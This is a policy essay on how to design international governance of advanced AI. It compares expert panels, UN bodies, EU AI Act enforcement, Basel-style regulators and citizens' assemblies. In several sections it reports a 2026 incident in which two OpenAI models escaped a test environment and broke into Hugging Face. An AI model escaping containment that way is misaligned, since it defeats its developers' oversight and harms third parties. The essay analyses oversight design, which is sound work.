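# Expert Panels and the Design of an International Body to Govern Advanced AI

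## What an international AI body would do, and what exists now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a series of levels with no single cutoff. The term is hardly precise enough for a law, so lawmakers tend to use categories that are easier to identify or measure. One is the frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Another is based on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, presumes that a general-purpose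 model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training computation is useful for this purpose because a developer knows the amount before anyone has tested the model, though it only roughly indicates what the model can do.

Since 2023, politicians, company heads and researchers have proposed international bodies to govern advanced AI. Many of the proposals rest on an expert panel, a group of specialists from computer science, ethics, law and policy who serve as individuals and assess evidence or give advice. A panel is a natural choice because few diplomats can judge a claim about what a frontier model can do. But whether it makes a good foundation depends on what the body is for, because "govern" covers several quite different kinds of work.

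### Five jobs

An international body might assess evidence, write rules, inspect developers, respond to emergencies, or enforce. These jobs call for different people and different powers.

Assessing evidence means reading the research and reporting what it supports. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists run no experiments for it. Such reports are not binding, but they can matter a good deal. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that assessments with both scientific credibility and political legitimacy helped set off collective action on climate and biodiversity. Oweke adds that institutions lose authority when they fail to balance the two.

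Writing rules means deciding what developers must do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes rules for aircraft and airports. Inspectors check on site. Those from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material, and AI inspectors would need access to models, records and staff inside companies. Inspection requires a technical body with permanent expert staff, because a panel that meets a few times a year could not do it. In an emergency, somebody has to decide within hours or days whom to warn and what to shut down. Enforcement means penalizing those who break the rules, for example with a fine or a ban from a market.

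Older regimes seldom give all of these functions to one organisation. When the IAEA finds a breach, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a study of existing institutions and their lessons for AI, divides the functions in a similar way, using ICAO as its example for standards, the IPCC for scientific consensus, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, for emerging risks to global stability. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expected AI to end up with a "regime complex", meaning several institutions with separate functions, and so far they have been right.

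### Two problems of timing

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law, and the EU AI Act illustrates its scale. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, a year later, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

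In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), and the panel's first report put the doubling time for the complexity of AI tasks at four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, complexity would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports and at least thirtyfold over a panel member's three-year term, though the trend may not last that long.

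David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology's course most easily early on, when they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and difficult. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, describes the same problem. Governments need evidence to govern AI well, but the time to act may have passed once the evidence is clear.

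The pacing problem and the problem of not knowing early on what rules to write need different remedies. Quick amendment helps with pacing, but even a legislature that could rewrite its rules overnight would still lack that early knowledge. To deal with the second problem, a body has to find things out sooner, which is an argument for testing and inspection, and it has to write rules that are easy to undo. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, on both problems. He said AI capabilities "are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt".

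The dilemma does not settle whether to act early. At a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (The Next Web, 2026). Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, replied in effect that guardrails nearly always cost less before a disaster than repairs do after it. The two sides are guessing differently about which is easier to reverse, a bad early rule or a harm that nobody prevented. Designers can influence part of the answer, because a bad rule is easier to undo if it has an expiry date.

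### Where the call for an expert body came from

Two comparisons shaped the debate in 2023, one to the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, and the other to the IPCC, which reviews climate research. In May OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would probably need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect systems and require audits. The next month António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favour an agency on that model. In October Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an AI version of the IPCC.

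The UN went the second way. Guterres convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with members who sat as individuals. The UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI's *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), whose English title is *Governing AI for Humanity*, gave the majority's consensus and did not commit any member to every point. It made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
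- a regular policy dialogue between governments
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network to build capacity in countries that lack it
- a global fund for AI
- a global framework for AI data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The members also considered an international agency that could monitor, verify and enforce. They did not recommend one, but said governments might need it if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

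Governments agreed to the panel and the dialogue in September 2024 as part of the UN's Global Digital Compact. Chesterman and Hall, who both took part in the Advisory Body's work, now think it is time for an agency. The agency they sketch would keep a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build regulatory skill and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would have much less power than a nuclear inspectorate, since it would not license every model and nothing in the sketch lets it fine companies or enter their premises.

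### What each body may do now

Six arrangements cover parts of the field in late 2026. Two are the UN panel and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. China launched a third, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2026. The International AI Safety Report, a review of research chaired by Bengio, grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Several governments run institutes that test AI models, and the institutes have formed a network. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, applies the AI Act to general-purpose models with advice from its own scientific panel.

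| Body | Assess evidence | Write rules | Inspect developers | Respond to emergencies | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Yes: an annual report and thematic briefs | No | No | No, though it may publish a brief afterwards | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Hears the panel's report | No: it discusses, and may reach "common understandings" | No | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (still in preparation in November 2026) | No stated role | May align members' rules and technical standards | No | No | No |
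| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Network of government AI institutes | Develops shared methods of measurement | No | No power of its own | No | No |
| EU AI Office and its scientific panel | Yes: the panel can raise alerts about systemic risks | Guidance under EU law | Yes, for models on the EU market | In part: it can demand answers and order corrections | Yes, within the EU |

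Only the first column is well filled. No worldwide body writes binding rules or has the power to inspect a developer, take charge in an emergency or penalise anyone. A new expert panel would take on the only job that two global bodies already do. Bengio heads one of them and co-chairs the other.

The UN panel has a narrow mandate. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel synthesises existing research and issues a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report once a year. It therefore relies on what developers and academics choose to publish. Its remit excludes military AI, and its secretariat relies on "existing resources" and voluntary contributions. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", and the Dialogue does not regulate or enforce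 either.

In mid-2025 the UN looked set to go a little further on AI rules than it did. CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance, traces the change in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. A June draft anticipated a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which would not have been binding. The July draft replaced this with negotiations on a declaration. The version that governments adopted in August asks the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold consultations and agree on "common understandings". The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, concludes that these UN processes cannot produce binding law on AI and notes that nobody involved in them is discussing a treaty.

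Magliveras thinks the World AI Cooperation Organization might fill that space, perhaps with binding principles. Its founding agreement lists aligning "governance rules and technical standards" among its functions, for civilian AI only. But SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives three main priorities: building capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and supporting the UN. These are closer to development aid and trade promotion than to regulation. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China ratified it first. In November, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was still working to get it running.

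The network of government institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members are working out shared ways to evaluate models. These methods would be useful to any future inspectorate, but they do not give anyone access to a company to inspect it.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has had the power to demand documents from a model's provider (Article 91 of the EU AI Act), evaluate the model and require access to it (Article 92), and order corrective measures (Article 93). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Staffing may limit the Office more than the law does. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit just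 before the powers took effect.

An incident that summer tested what these bodies could do in an emergency. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, 高 reports. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on this incident, on 21 September. In a press release on the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. The EU's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October. It then supplied questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic, another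 leading developer, including whether such incidents had affected the EU, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This work may be valuable, but it came weeks or months late, and no international body had the job of acting while the agents were loose.

Enforcement, too, exists only in Europe. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This gives the EU real leverage over foreign companies that want European customers. But the Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it has little, if any, power over a model that a developer tests at home and never offers in Europe.

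## Deciding what experts should do and what they should not decide

Two global bodies already assess evidence about AI. The case for building governance on another expert panel therefore has to be that the panel should do more than assess, or that nothing else can work without it. Supporters of panels usually argue the latter. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Rules for AGI need technical facts, judgements of value and workable law.
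2. No one discipline supplies all three.
3. So the people who make the rules must draw on several disciplines.
4. So a mixed expert panel must be the foundation of AGI governance.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, computer scientists could advise that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. That advice did not settle how much risk justifies extra duties for a developer, which is a value judgement. Lawyers then had to turn the number into something a regulator could use, which is why the threshold creates a presumption that the provider can try to rebut.

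Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 needs two further premises. The first is that whoever supplies an input should also make the decision. This is false in ordinary life, where a surgeon supplies the facts about an operation and the patient decides whether to have it. The second is that all the inputs have to come from a single body.

In a single body, lawyers and engineers can correct each other, but separate bodies can do this too. A lawyer can tell an engineer that a test result would never stand up in court, and the engineer can tell the lawyer that a draft definition covers every spreadsheet. The EU's scientific panel and the AI Office had this kind of exchange when the panel supplied the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic and the Office backed them with its legal power. Mixed groups may also judge better, though that matters more for how to choose a panel than for whether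 one panel should be responsible for everything.

The argument also assumes that a discipline can supply values. Ethicists can show that two principles conflict, or that a policy has a consequence its supporters would reject. But they disagree with one another about how much risk is worth taking, and it is hard to see why an ethicist's answer should outrank that of a person who bears the risk.

### Bank regulation as a test

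Because step 4 uses the word "must", a single international body that does its job without such a panel would refute the claim. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is such a body. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set it up in 1974 after the collapse of Herstatt, a West German bank, caused losses at banks abroad. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, which send their own officials. Nobody sits as an independent individual, and no seat is reserved for an ethicist.

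In 1988 the Basel Committee agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard. The Committee's decisions have no legal force. Its members promise to write them into their own rules, and national supervisors then deal with banks that fall short.

The officials on the Basel Committee are experts, but they are members because of the offices they hold, which let them carry out what they agree. The Committee's mixed record is a better argument for panels than its members' expertise. Its 2004 revision let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their assets were, and the 2008 crisis showed that many banks had far too little capital. Outsiders with no ties to banking might have objected to the revision. The Committee therefore refutes the claim that a panel is necessary,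 but leaves open whether one would help.

It also suggests that national regulators with serious penalties may be more basic than a panel. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, likened outside monitoring of his company by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to the work of bank regulators. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. Few countries have an AI regulator with such penalties. If governments founded a Basel Committee for AI today, it would mostly bring together officials who could not carry out what they agreed.

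### Informing, proposing and deciding

People who argue about the role of experts often have different roles in mind. Experts can inform others by reporting what the evidence supports, for example that a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They can propose rules that others are free to reject. They can also make decisions that bind other people unless someone with authority overturns them.

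In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included senior scientists at the leading companies, who know the technology as well as anyone does, but the statement had no binding force.

If an expert panel gives governments only one proposal, it can end up making the decision for them. Governments that meet for two days a year to discuss AI will not redraft a technical text, so whoever drafts it settles most of its content. A panel can reduce this problem by offering several options and explaining the drawbacks of each.

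Experts make value judgments even when they only inform decisions. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. A panel asked whether a model is dangerous likewise has to weigh a false alarm against a missed danger. Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people act on them. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that settling on a probability is itself accepting a hypothesis.

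Jeffrey's advice still seems right for a panel whenever its members can put a rough number on a risk. Otherwise, they can at least publish the standard of proof they used, so that governments know which kind of mistake they tried hardest to avoid. The line between facts and values is blurred, but it is clear enough to help divide the work.

### Experts with binding votes

One of the more detailed proposals for letting experts decide concerns a national project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks what would make AGI development safer if the US government brought it under direct control, but takes no position on whether it should. She proposes seven measures, including a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse the project's main decisions.

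The board would vote at a series of checkpoints:

- before training of a new model starts
- between the main training run and the later training that refines the model
- before staff use the model inside the project, for example to speed up research
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

Before each step, the technical staff would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. Going ahead would require a supermajority. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that carry less risk and are easy to reverse.

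Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run at once, but keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people. The President could also order a halt. If nobody below the board settled the matter, the board would decide whether training resumed.

The reason to give a board of experts a binding vote is that the board can then stop a project's work, whereas people under pressure find advice easy to ignore. The people running a project have a motive to treat an inconclusive test as a pass if they fear a foreign rival. Hastings-Woodhouse also expects that, without safeguards, the project's incentives would favour staff with less cautious views of the risks.

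The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gave its scientists no such vote. In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Most of its members were government officials, and four physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised it as a scientific panel. On 1 June the Committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. A group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, urged demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. The four physicists reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

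Giving the four physicists a binding vote would probably have changed nothing, because they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Their remark about competence is the more useful lesson because it applies to the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. The board's members would judge whether a safety case meets the standard, and they would also set the standard by choosing how much risk is acceptable.

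Technical experts are the right people to judge the safety case, but setting the standard it must meet is not a purely technical decision. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the US nuclear regulator, which requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate how often a design would melt down, but they cannot calculate whether the right figure is 10,000 years rather than 1,000 or 100,000. She also suggests that the project might tolerate less risk of irreversibly losing control of an AI than of power becoming concentrated. Someone who has lived under a dictatorship might rank those risks differently without making any technical mistake.

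Letting experts enforce limits on AI models but not choose them would keep most of what is attractive in the proposal. In British monetary policy, the government sets the inflation target, and a committee of experts at the Bank of England takes binding votes on interest rates. An AI board could likewise take binding votes on whether a model stays within a limit that somebody else chose.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, anyone can look up the inflation rate afterwards, but Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Second, the board would get its authority from Congress. There is no world legislature, so governments would have to give an international version its power by treaty.

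### Advice from experts, decisions by governments

The UN leaves decisions to governments. Its expert panel only informs them, and the Global Dialogue is meant to build agreement among them (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). The UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first Dialogue (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

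There are good reasons to leave decisions to governments rather than expert panels. Governments can pass laws, pay inspectors and keep a product off the market, so a rule they did not choose is unlikely to last. Some of them also answer to voters, which no scientist on a panel does. And a panel that prescribes nothing is more likely to keep members from rival countries, although the United States still objected to this one.

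Governments, however, may not decide anything. The Dialogue can reach "common understandings" at most, and the government with the most influence over frontier AI wants to press on. In September 2026, President Trump was asked about calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from that year, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded their questions differently, and these answers do not show what people would give up to slow AI. Still, the gap between the president's position and public opinion is wide enough to show that even an elected government can poorly represent its public's views on a particular risk.

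AI companies are now judging for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Altman may be right, but as Austin points out, nobody elected him to make that judgement. A body that only informs governments leaves such choices with company heads until governments take them up.

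### Limits set by citizens

Another possibility is to ask the public directly. Landemore, Sorota and Tang called for randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (June 2023). The usual form is a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen at random who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Random selection produces a group that roughly resembles the population. It also makes lobbying harder, because companies can't know in advance who will be chosen.

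Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, still thinks a global assembly would be best, but fears there may be no time for one. In August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a consultation in three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models turn the answers into a draft statement, which can show where regions disagree.
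2. People discuss the questions with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Countries and regions hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible. These feed into a global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, which can ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

The faster tiers have precedents. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and used them to refine a model. In some areas its answers were less biased than those of the company's standard model. Two years later Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users, in 159 countries, in a single week. Meta ran small-group discussions online in 2022 with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Companies can collect many people's views quickly, but people who use chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity,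 and Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She points out that the men who wrote early democratic constitutions left women out, and that later generations corrected this. But the correction took more than a century in some countries, so the comparison offers little reassurance about a proposal whose main appeal is speed.

The models that would do the summarising are a more serious worry. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey of opinion in 88 countries. The models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or more individualist than those of any society surveyed. Such a model could bias the draft without anyone noticing, and it would belong to one of the companies the draft is supposed to constrain. Landemore suggests having several models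 debate, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but she concedes that a few companies would still control them all. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more hopeful, and expects AI summaries to let civic assemblies grow to tens of thousands of people while discussion stays in small groups. Even so, a draft produced by the first tier alone should carry little weight.

Real assemblies on AI have dealt with more local questions. In Snohomish County, Washington State, 40 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Another 40 people met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals, which appear in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). So people chosen by lot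 can agree on answers to questions about AI. But a county's use of AI is little guide to whether they could agree on an acceptable risk of catastrophe, which is a much harder question.

The outcome of a global consultation would not bind anyone. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court enforces it. She hopes countries would join for fear of being excluded from joint safety research or favourable deals on chips.

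France's Citizens' Convention on Climate shows how much an assembly's effect depends on the government's response. Its 150 members met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post in favour of assemblies, says more than 60% of the proposals are now policy. But in 2021 the members gave the government an average mark of about 3 out of 10 for how it had taken up their work.

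### Could an assembly slow the race?

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, give an assembly the more ambitious task of helping rivals trust each other enough to slow down. They begin by asking why companies keep racing when their leaders say they would like to ease off. They think the race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and any of them can leave to catch a hare. All of them would rather share the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only when he stops trusting the others to stay.

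Some made-up payoffs show why the difference matters. Suppose two countries each get 4 if both pace their AI development and 2 if both race, but a country that paces while the other races gets 0. Let *p* be one country's estimate of the probability that its rival will pace.

- **Stag hunt:** racing alone pays 3. The country expects 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*, from racing. Pacing is the better choice once *p* is above two-thirds.
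- **Prisoner's dilemma:** racing alone pays 5. The country now expects 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, from racing. That is more than 4*p* even when *p* is 1, so no amount of trust makes pacing worthwhile.

If the race is a stag hunt, the players need assurance more than coercion. Landemore and Tang say this takes verification and a witness whom every side believes. For that witness, they look to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, would not convince a rival government.

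Their case depends on the view that a brief lead is worth little if the race could end in disaster for everyone, including the winner. Trump's remark about winning implies the opposite, and a leader who believes he gains most by racing while others hold back will see himself as being in a prisoner's dilemma. A trusted witness would not change his mind, but penalties might, and so might good evidence that the lead endangers whoever holds it, which an expert panel could supply. An assembly would also depend on experts for verification, since its members could not see for themselves whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace.

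### Four tasks for an assembly

Supporters of experts and supporters of citizens disagree partly because they treat governance as one task. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides governance into four tasks and asks which suit an assembly.

**Values.** Someone has to decide what a society wants from AI and how much risk it will accept to get it. Xiyue considers citizens' assemblies exceptionally well suited to this because the task requires reflection on common purposes and is seldom urgent. The French climate convention had a similar task. It started with a long-term emissions target and worked out policies to meet it, considering who would bear the burden.

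An assembly of people chosen by lot is badly suited to working out the cause of a technical incident, because most of them lack the training. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators needed to learn quickly how OpenAI's models had got out and what they had reached. An assembly also takes time to convene, and explaining the break-in to a large group could help somebody repeat it. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes running many citizen juries in parallel to keep up with the technology, but the jurors would still lack the training.

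In an emergency, officials have to act fast while staying within what the public would accept. Xiyue argues that an assembly should help set the limits beforehand, so that officials can act at once within them. For example, the assembly might agree that inspectors can make a company disconnect a model for three days, and that governments must decide on anything longer.

An assembly could later judge whether institutions had acted legitimately. In the Hugging Face case, its members might ask whether regulators had used their powers properly or had left them unused for too long.

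Xiyue's division rests on reasoning about what each task requires, and no international body has tried it. It is persuasive on diagnosis. Setting values is harder than it looks, because citizens will state a limit in ordinary words and experts will have to turn it into a test. If an assembly says that AI must stay under human control, a technical body has to choose what to measure and what counts as a pass, and it can end up making much of the value judgement itself. The experts should therefore take the draft test back to the assembly and ask whether it captures what the members meant. Review has a similar weakness, because the assembly would learn what happened from experts, perhaps the same ones whose conduct it was judging. It would therefore need its own advisers.

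An international body could do all this without a permanent world assembly. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out several options. One was an expert group with money to commission deliberation from existing assemblies, for instance by asking a standing climate assembly about AI's environmental effects. Another was a network of local dialogues that follow a common framework and contribute to a global report. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build such deliberation into international AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next UN Global Dialogue.

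### Who should do which job

Experts have the best claim to make binding decisions about findings of fact and about short emergency halts, where delay can be harmful and a mistake is fairly easy to undo. Governments should decide rules and penalties, because only they can carry them out. The hardest question is who should set the acceptable level of risk. Citizens have the best claim, but for now they can only make recommendations, so governments should have to respond to them publicly before adopting a rule. In the table, "decide" means that a group's choice binds others.

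| Job | Experts | Governments | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Decide what the evidence supports and how sure they are | Put questions and pay for the work | Put questions |
| Write rules | Propose tests and thresholds, with more than one option | Decide, and answer the citizens' recommendations in public | Recommend how much risk is acceptable, before drafting starts |
| Inspect developers | Permanent technical staff decide what to examine and what they found | Give inspectors legal access | None during an inspection |
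| Respond to emergencies | Diagnose the problem; decide on short halts within agreed limits | Decide on anything longer | Help set the limits beforehand; review the response afterwards |
| Enforce | Report breaches | Decide on penalties and impose them | Review whether inspectors and governments acted properly |

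## Choosing the experts

The UN filled its AI panel in less than six months, between August 2025 and February 2026. Each step of the procedure favoured some kinds of expert over others, and the final membership reflects this.

### How the UN filled 40 seats

Governments first had to agree on who would nominate the experts. Oweke, the former UN negotiator, recalls in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted governments to be more involved in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The text they adopted has something for both sides. Anyone could apply, but the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominated. The selection then went as follows:

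1. The UN General Assembly set the criteria in August 2025. Members needed outstanding expertise in AI or a related field and an interdisciplinary perspective, and the panel as a whole had to balance regions and genders. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.
2. Applications opened on 25 September and closed on 31 October. Candidates filled in a form and sent a CV of up to three pages, in English, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The post is unpaid.
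3. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, the United Nations reports, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat.
4. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. They were the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which also coordinates the panel's secretariat.
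5. On 4 February 2026 Guterres recommended 40 people for the 40 seats, so governments had no spare candidates to choose between.
6. The General Assembly appointed everyone on the list. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development.
7. On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs. One had to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, and they chose Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

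The panel is impressively diverse on measures that are easy to count. It has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States reached the limit of two members per country, and Princeton University and ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, reached the same limit for institutions.

But the limit on nationality does not restrict where members work. In *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) counted nine members based in the United States and four in the United Kingdom. Eight of the 40 members are nationals of African countries, but only three members work in Africa. Kherroubi Garcia does not regard this as a great loss, because people who move abroad keep their identities and gain experience. That is a fair point about background, but a member who works in Kampala is better placed than one in New Jersey to notice how AI tools perform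 in Ugandan hospitals.

The General Assembly wanted an interdisciplinary panel but set no minimum for any discipline. People would notice if 35 of the 40 members were men or if nobody came from Latin America, but far fewer would notice if there were only one economist. Reviewers who have to meet several requirements with 40 seats will therefore tend to neglect the mix of disciplines.

### What the members work on

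The United Nations' *Panel Members* page has a short biography of each expert. Judging by the main field of work in each biography, 31 of the 40 experts work in computing. Computing here includes AI, data science, human–computer interaction and language technology, even when the member studies their social effects.

| Main field | Members |
|---|---|
| Computing and AI | 31 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Medicine | 1 |
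| Philosophy | 1 |
| Journalism | 1 |
| Children's rights online | 1 |
| AI governance | 1 |
| Economics | 1 |
| Coastal and environmental science | 1 |

The last two are borderline. Leslie Teo used to be chief economist of GIC, a Singaporean investment fund, but now leads the development of AI products. Awa Bousso Dramé is an AI scientist who runs a company called CoastGIS. If both counted as computing, the split would be 33 to 7. Kherroubi Garcia classified some members differently but also found a clear bias towards computer science and engineering, with two physicists and one person from each of six other fields.

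The figure of 31 makes the panel look a little more uniform than it is. Aleksandra Korolova of Princeton, for example, holds a joint post in computer science and public affairs and studies AI's effects on society. But the panel's first report covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights and democracy, and child safety, and the panel has at most one specialist in several of them. It can consult outsiders informally, which helps, but they have no say over the final wording. People who call for a panel of computer scientists, ethicists, lawyers and policy experts usually imagine a more even mix.

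The UN also received a proposal for a more technical design. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a central committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups, each chaired by a committee member, on capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and the UN's development goals. Organising the experts by topic makes gaps in knowledge easy to see. However, staffing a group on AI's impacts with technical experts would create the same imbalance that the UN ended up with anyway.

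### Two other ways to build a panel

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates the people who write it from those who represent countries and organisations. It has more than 30 writers under a chair, Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for the text. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback only. Senior researchers, companies and civil society groups also commented. The writers considered all these comments and used them "where appropriate".

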